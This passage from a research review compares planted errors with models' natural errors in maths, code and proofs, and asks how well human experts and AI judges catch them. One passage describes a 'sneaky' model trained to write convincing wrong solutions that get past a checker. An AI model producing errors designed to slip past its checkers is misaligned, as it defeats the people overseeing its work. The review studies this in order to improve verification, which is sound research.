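| Arguments about whether a program works | 92% | 93% | 60% |
| Answers to medical exam questions | 44% | 92% | 34% |
| Sentences about law | 82% | 96% | 59% |
| Sentences about surgery | 90% | 92% | 85% |
| Sentences about Lojban, a constructed language | 87% | 99% | 87% |

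Only the programs contain planted errors. GPT-4 inserted a bug into each flawed program, and the researchers kept bugs that GPT-4 then failed to notice when asked to look. The experts still caught 98%. Their instructions required them to give either an input on which the program fails or four on which it works, so they could test their verdicts directly, which readers of a written proof usually can't do.

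The clinicians, by contrast, recognized fewer than half of the wrong medical answers. The researchers chose questions that GPT-4 tended to get wrong, and its answers contained natural errors supported by long explanations. Clinicians spent a median of 29 minutes on each question and could look things up, so haste doesn't explain the low score.

Experts did worst on arguments that reached the right verdict about a program for the wrong reason. Their description of the flaw matched the reference in 26% of cases. Recchia and colleagues point out that experts also disagreed with each other about these arguments. In some of the apparent misses, experts may therefore have found real flaws that the reference description doesn't mention.

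In the earlier paper *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a model to produce hard-to-notice errors in solutions to school mathematics problems. As Recchia and colleagues describe it, a "helpful" model earned rewards for correct solutions, while a "sneaky" one earned them for wrong solutions that looked convincing. Another model learned to tell the correct solutions from the wrong ones. This made the solutions easier to check than training for correctness alone, but somewhat less accurate.

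Kirchner and colleagues also had people check the solutions. A sneaky model can search for errors that get past a particular checker, which someone planting errors from a list cannot do. But nobody chooses where the model makes its error, so the location isn't known in advance. The study focused on whether the checker's verdict was right.

### Readers who expect the model to be right

Readers' beliefs about a model can change how they judge its work. Partway through the medical study, Recchia and colleagues began telling clinicians that the model got only 20% of these questions right. One clinician, who answered every question, then agreed with the model less often (58% of the time, down from 69%) and with the official answer more often (58%, up from 46%). The other clinicians' judgments hardly changed. The warning came only with the later questions, so practice or a difference between the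 questions could also explain the first clinician's improvement.

More often, people know that a model is usually right. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) told participants that a model was correct most of the time but not always. In their first study, 192 people recruited online answered difficult questions with two possible answers, before and after talking to GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions.

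Half of the participants first read arguments for both answers. This made them more accurate when the model was wrong, but it didn't improve accuracy overall. The opposing argument may also have led some people to doubt right answers.

In the second study, participants read GPT-4's long answers and researched the claims online. The model also gave one group guidance on how to check its answers. Both groups became more confident in the answers after their research, even in the wrong ones. People who have a chance to check an answer may therefore still miss an error in it.

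Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed data from Bowman and colleagues (2022), in which people working with a model did better than either did alone. On factual questions, participants who had longer conversations with the model were less likely to answer correctly. The researchers suggest that many participants answered the questions they knew and deferred to the model on the rest, which raises the overall score without anyone having to find a flaw in the model's reasoning. Harder questions may also have led to longer conversations.

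These experiments tested how well people judge answers, not how well they locate a wrong step. But they show why overall accuracy is a poor measure of checking, because a participant in the first study who always accepted the model's answer would have been right 75% of the time without catching any errors.

### Designing a study of human readers

A study of how well people find planted errors needs error-free solutions as controls, because otherwise a reader who objects to everything gets a perfect score. The study by Alcock and Weber has this weakness if we consider only its one flawed proof, because some of the six students who rejected that proof might have rejected a valid one too.

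The best control is the original version of the same solution, shown to different people. Someone who sees both versions can compare them instead of checking the reasoning. The researcher should also have several experts read the original versions in advance. Five of the 12 mathematicians in the eye-tracking study rejected a proof that education researchers had treated as valid, so a rater who rejects an original version might not be making a mistake.

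Errors should also be fairly rare, and participants shouldn't know how rare. A person who knows that half the solutions are flawed has a reason to keep searching after finding nothing, and can guess "flawed" when in doubt. Someone checking a model that is usually right may stop sooner.

The share of flawed solutions also affects how far we can trust a reader's objections. Suppose a reader flags 80% of flawed solutions and 10% of clean ones. If half of the solutions are flawed, 89% of those the reader flags will actually be flawed. If only 5% are flawed, the figure falls to 30%, even though the reader is just as good at telling the two apart.

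But rare errors make a study expensive. To measure a catch rate near 50% to within 10 percentage points, a researcher needs about 96 judgments of flawed solutions, assuming that the judgments are independent:

| Share of solutions with an error | Solutions people have to read | Reading time at five minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 192 | 16 hours |
| 10% | 960 | 80 hours |
| 5% | 1,920 | 160 hours |

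A cheaper option is to use a high share for most participants and a low share for a smaller group. Comparing the two groups would show whether the high share makes people search harder.

Participants should have to say where the error is. In the study by Lim and colleagues, participants flagged 26 of 27 flawed solutions in the template format and 22 of 24 in the plain chain of thought. By that measure alone, the template looks at least as good as the plain chain. But the researchers also asked where the error was, and people often blamed the wrong step.

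Experts often disagree about exactly which step contains the error, so the researcher should decide before the study which neighbouring steps to accept as correct answers. Asking for a short explanation also helps, because a participant can name the right step by luck.

Researchers should record how long people spend on each solution, so that they can distinguish participants who skimmed a proof from those who studied it without understanding the flaw. Participants who skimmed may need only more time, while the others may need training or help. Selden and Selden's students did much better after rereading and discussing the arguments, so a score from a quick first reading can understate what people can find.

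Important differences can still be missed if you only measure total time. The students and mathematicians in the eye-tracking study didn't differ significantly in how long they took, but they divided that time differently between words and formulas. A researcher without an eye tracker could show one step at a time and record the time spent on each. But that would make it harder for readers to move back and forth between lines, which the mathematicians did far more than the students.

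## Whether planted errors resemble the errors models make

We can expect a judge that catches 90% of planted errors to catch about 90% of natural ones only if the planted errors resemble the natural ones in type, location and how easy they are to notice.

The kind of error matters because judges find some kinds more easily than others. Suppose a judge catches 95% of false calculations but only 40% of wrong plans, in which the solution calculates the wrong thing correctly. It scores 95% on a dataset of altered arithmetic. If a third of a model's errors are false calculations and the rest are wrong plans, the judge catches only about 58% of the model's errors. In general, if a share wₖ of natural errors are of kind k, and the judge catches a share cₖ of that kind, its overall catch rate is w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … A researcher who knows the shares can therefore correct for a difference in kind, but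 only if the judge catches planted and natural errors of the same kind equally often.

Planted errors can differ from models' own errors in where they occur and how visible they are. Planted errors in PRMBench tend to come later in the solution than natural errors in ProcessBench. A planted error can also fit poorly with the text around it. In *Beyond Imitation*, Teo, Yamada and colleagues (2026) had a language model plant contradictions in AI conference papers. Human raters checked 50 of them and found that 34% didn't fit coherently with the neighbouring sentences.

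Planted errors aren't always easier to find, though. For *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, OpenAI asked contractors to insert bugs that an AI critic missed in at least one of three attempts. The inserted bugs were harder for people to find than the natural bugs in the same study, and more severe on average. But the natural set included only bugs that a rater had noticed. Any collection of natural errors has this bias to some extent, because it leaves out the errors its annotators missed.

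### Comparisons with the same error

Even an unrealistic error can be useful for comparing two readers, two formats or two positions in a chain, because the researcher can keep the error the same and change one other thing. Lim and colleagues compared their six formats this way.

*Self-Correction Bench* (Tsui, 2025) uses planted errors to test whether models are worse at correcting an error in their own answer than the same error in a user's message. On school problems, 14 models averaged 88.1% correct answers when the error was in the user's message and 18.3% when it was in their own answer. A lack of knowledge can't explain the gap, because the problem and the error were the same in both cases. The gap was smaller, 62.0% against 20.0%, with natural errors that another model had made, taken from PRM800K.

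Tsui warns that the size of the gap doesn't show how often models fail to correct themselves in ordinary use. Llama-3.1-8B reached the right answer after 65.2% of the errors planted in the user's message. When Tsui put the model's own errors from ProcessBench there instead, it reached the right answer after only 12.4%, even with the olympiad problems left out. Part of this difference comes from the problems, since a model makes its own errors on problems that are hard for it.

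A comparison of formats that uses planted errors can also fail to hold for models' own errors if a format helps with only some kinds of error. Setting out the plan separately, for example, might help people notice a wrong plan but not a wrong sum. The study by Lim and colleagues couldn't show this because its planted errors were all wrong calculations or false premises.

Software engineers have a similar debate about mutants, which are small faults planted in a program to see how many a set of tests catches. According to *An Empirical Study of the Realism of Mutants in Deep Learning* (2025), mutants are useful when the tests that catch them may also catch real faults. Earlier studies reviewed in *Assessing Test Case Prioritization on Real Faults and Mutants* (2018) found that carefully selected mutants can give a good indication of how well tests catch real faults. But *On the Risks of using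 LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) warns that standard mutants may include too many simple arithmetic and logic bugs and too few faulty algorithms. By the 2025 paper's standard, planted errors in proofs don't have to look natural, as long as the judges that find more of them also find more natural errors.

### Failed solutions with no false equation

*Detection Is Not Enough* (Hegde, 2026) measured how often wrong solutions contain false arithmetic. LLaMA-2-7B-chat, a small model from 2023, attempted problems from GSM8K, and a program extracted and checked the equations in its solutions. Only 32.9% of the failed solutions contained a false equation.

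In one problem, Janet eats three of her ducks' 16 eggs, bakes with four and sells the rest for $2 each. The model wrote 16 × 3 = 48, 48 − 3 = 45, 45 − 4 = 41 and 2 × 41 = 82. All four equations are true, but the first multiplies the eggs laid by the eggs eaten for no reason, and the right answer is $18.

Another program sorted 1,068 failures by type:

| Type of failure | Share |
|---|---|
| Wrong plan, sound arithmetic | 23.8% |
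| Misread question, solved a different problem | 23.7% |
| Computation error in a good plan | 12.7% |
| Needed intermediate result never calculated | 10.7% |
| Symbols set up but never solved for | 8.8% |
| Not classified | 8.2% |
| Never engaged with the question | 6.8% |
| Solution cut off | 5.2% |

The shares are approximate because the program sorted the failures by fixed rules. Some failures without a false equation are also easy to spot, such as solutions that stop partway. Only 12.7% of the failures are computation errors in a good plan, so about a fifth of all failures contain a false equation but have some other main fault.

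A judge that only recomputed equations could therefore get a perfect score on a dataset of altered results and still miss two thirds of this model's failures. Hegde's detector also checked other features, such as whether the solution used all the numbers in the question, but it flagged only 12% of the wrong-plan failures, compared with 18.3% of correct solutions.

Researchers can plant errors that leave the arithmetic correct, as Li and colleagues did when they changed 168 / 3 = 56 to 168 / 2 = 84. Tsui had GPT-4.1 plant misreadings, faulty plans, and mistakes in carrying out a plan. Researchers can also have a model solve a slightly altered question and present its solution as an answer to the original. The first error is then the first step that uses the altered fact.

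LLaMA-2-7B-chat solved only 27.8% of the test problems, so its failures may be weak evidence about stronger models. In *Catch It Where It Happens*, Elimelech, Shalyt and Kaminer (2026) used a similar program to check three newer models on symbolic mathematics. It flagged a false identity in about 22% of all answers by Qwen3-4B, 42% of those by Gemma-4-12B and 54% of those by Qwen3-30B.

These are shares of all answers, not just wrong ones. Qwen3-4B got about 77% of its answers wrong, so at most 29% of its wrong answers contained a flagged identity, which is close to Hegde's figure. Qwen3-30B got 38% wrong, so many of its flagged answers were right. The model may have recovered from the flagged errors, or the program may have raised false alarms. Qwen3-30B also wrote nearly twice as much per answer as Qwen3-4B, which gave it more chances to make an error the program could detect. The share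 of errors that show up as false equations therefore has to be measured for each model and task.

False equations may matter even less in proofs. *Can LLMs Prove Robotic Path Planning Optimality?* (2026) classifies the errors in models' failed proofs. Its categories include reversed inequalities, missing edge cases, overgeneralization, unsupported assumptions and proofs of a narrower problem than the one set. Reversed inequalities are easy to plant, but changing a single number or symbol would rarely produce the other errors.

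### Training on planted errors and testing on natural ones

If planted errors resemble natural ones, a model that learns to correct planted errors should get better at correcting its own. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025), in *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*, tested this by having three models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters multiply four-digit numbers and solve 4 × 4 Sudoku puzzles.

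Each model had two versions for each task. One was trained only on correct chains. The other was trained on a set in which 20% of the chains contained one to four planted errors at random steps. Each planted error was followed by the words "Ah! I made a mistake" and then the correct step. The training rewarded the model for predicting those words and the correct step, but not the error.

The researchers based the errors on mistakes that such models had made. In multiplication, these included wrong carries and changed digits. In Sudoku, they included illegal moves and moves that the board didn't yet force. To check the resemblance, the researchers took 100 natural multiplication errors from each model and used their program to generate 10,000 candidate errors for each of those steps. The candidates included the exact natural error in at least 95% of cases.

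They then cut chains off just after the first error and had the version trained on planted errors continue. Some of the chains contained planted errors, and others contained natural errors by the version trained only on correct chains:

| Model and task | What the model did | Planted errors | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, Sudoku | Recognized the error | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3 1B, multiplication | Recognized the error | 83% | 20% |
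| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | Recognized the error | 100% | 78% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, multiplication | Corrected the error | 99% | 40% |

Training on planted errors raised accuracy on whole multiplication problems by less than 5%. On Sudoku, it helped two of the models by roughly 10% but did not help Gemma.

Wu and colleagues attribute the failure to a mismatch between planted and natural errors, even though their program could produce nearly all of the natural ones. The mismatch may lie in where the errors occur. Planted errors are in random steps, which the model can often do correctly, so when it redoes one, its result will differ from the one in the chain. Natural errors occur in steps the model got wrong, and it may get the same wrong result if it redoes them. This would explain why the models often acknowledged a mistake and then repeated it.

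If so, how easy an error is to detect depends on the reader. When two steps contain the same wrong carry, a model may detect only the one it wouldn't have made itself. A judge with the same weaknesses as the model it checks could therefore do well on planted errors and badly on natural ones.

### Recovering from a flawed first step

Amjith and colleagues report a more encouraging result. They trained Qwen3-4B by reinforcement learning on 500 competition problems, with a reward that depended only on the final answer. In some versions, the model spent part of the training continuing from a flawed first step written by GPT-4o mini, which contained either a calculation error or a reasoning error.

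To test recovery, they built Perturbed-Math-100, a set of 100 new problems that each come with a flawed first step by GPT-4o mini. They also tested the models on 100 ordinary problems:

| Training | Ordinary problems solved | Perturbed-Math-100 solved |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31% | 20% |
| No flawed steps | 41% | 19% |
| Calculation errors | 37% | 21% |
| Reasoning errors | 38% | 23% |
| Both kinds of error | 41% | 24% |

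Amjith and colleagues suggest that reasoning errors helped more than calculation errors because they make the model judge whether a step is valid instead of just recomputing it. But the two scores differ by only two problems. Even the largest gain, from 19% to 24%, is five problems, and each score has a standard error of about four percentage points. They acknowledge that this rules out strong conclusions.

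If the gain is real, it doesn't conflict with the results of Wu and colleagues. Their models also learned to correct planted errors, and the training mostly failed only when they tested the models on natural errors. Perturbed-Math-100 contains only planted errors, written by the same model that wrote the flawed steps for training. Amjith and colleagues acknowledge that these errors may not match the ones that models or people make.

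The ordinary problems indirectly test whether the model can correct natural errors, because any mistakes there are its own. Training on both kinds of flawed step gave the same score on these problems, 41%, as training without them. So there is no sign that the model got better at correcting its own mistakes, although a test of 100 problems could easily miss a small improvement.

Wu and colleagues trained models to imitate written corrections, while Amjith and colleagues let the model find its own way to the right answer. The second method might carry over better to natural errors. Researchers could test this by stopping Qwen3-4B after one of its own wrong steps and comparing how often the versions recover.

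### Choosing errors from observed failures

One way to make planted errors resemble a model's own is to collect the model's failures, classify them, and plant the same types of error in the same proportions. Researchers often choose the mix in other ways. Chi and Wang adjusted theirs by hand so that the errors their rule templates produced most often would not dominate. Their training on logic errors helped only a little with mathematics.

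Wu and colleagues started from observed failures, and their results show that choosing the right types of error isn't enough. The errors should also fall on steps that the model tends to get wrong. One way to do this is to have the model attempt a chosen step many times and keep a wrong attempt. The error is then the model's own, and the researcher still knows where it is. Wang and colleagues collected wrong lines for Lean proofs in a similar way.

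Asking a language model to write realistic errors is less reliable. When Wu and colleagues tried this, the errors were often implausible or labeled as mistakes in the model's own output.

In *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025) trained a generator to produce errors that deceive a process reward model, while the reward model learned to detect them. Using this reward model raised accuracy on mathematics problems by an average of 3.4 percentage points over the strongest alternative. The errors get harder to detect as the reward model improves, but they don't necessarily become more natural. The gain shows that the errors are useful for training, but it doesn't show that a catch rate measured on them would apply to natural errors.

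### Scoring the same judge on both kinds

Researchers can't easily guarantee that planted errors resemble natural ones, so they should also test the judge on natural errors. When Mukherjee and colleagues ran this test, GPT-4o performed better on planted errors than on natural ones.

Teo and colleagues' system for reviewing research papers caught over 70% of the planted contradictions that affected a paper's main claims. It did much worse on papers that their authors had withdrawn because of an error, raising a problem similar to the one the authors gave in 26% of cases and exactly the same problem in 16%. The difference between planted and real errors may not fully explain this gap, because the withdrawn papers came mostly from mathematics and physics, while the system was built to review machine-learning papers. Some authors also described their error so vaguely that it was hard to tell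 whether a review had found it.

The system beat its competitors on both tests, so the planted errors identified the best system, but they exaggerated its lead. It caught about four times as many contradictions of main claims as the next best system. On the withdrawn papers, it scored 26% and the next best system scored 18% by the looser standard.

Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, had a similar experience with AI-written medical notes. They used notes with planted errors to set the score below which a judge should flag a note, but none of these thresholds worked on real notes. After they recalibrated it, one of their new methods found more errors than the best ordinary judge, with half as many false alarms.

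Training on planted errors can also prepare a critic for natural ones. OpenAI trained its code critic mostly on bugs that contractors had inserted, and the critic's reviews were more comprehensive than ChatGPT's on natural bugs as well as inserted ones. It may have helped that the contractors were editing code a model had written and had to make the bugs subtle.

A model can help label natural errors. In *ScalePRM*, Rahman, Gorantla and colleagues (2025) had a model check each solution 16 times and took the majority verdict on every step. These verdicts matched the researchers' own labels on 89% of 788 steps, compared with 76% for a single check.

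That isn't accurate enough for an answer key. If the disagreements were independent, all ten labels in a ten-step solution would match only about 31% of the time. Repeated checks by one model can also miss the same error every time, and a judge that misses it too would be marked correct. The verdicts are more useful for deciding which solutions experts should read first, as long as the experts also read a random sample of those in which the model found no errors.
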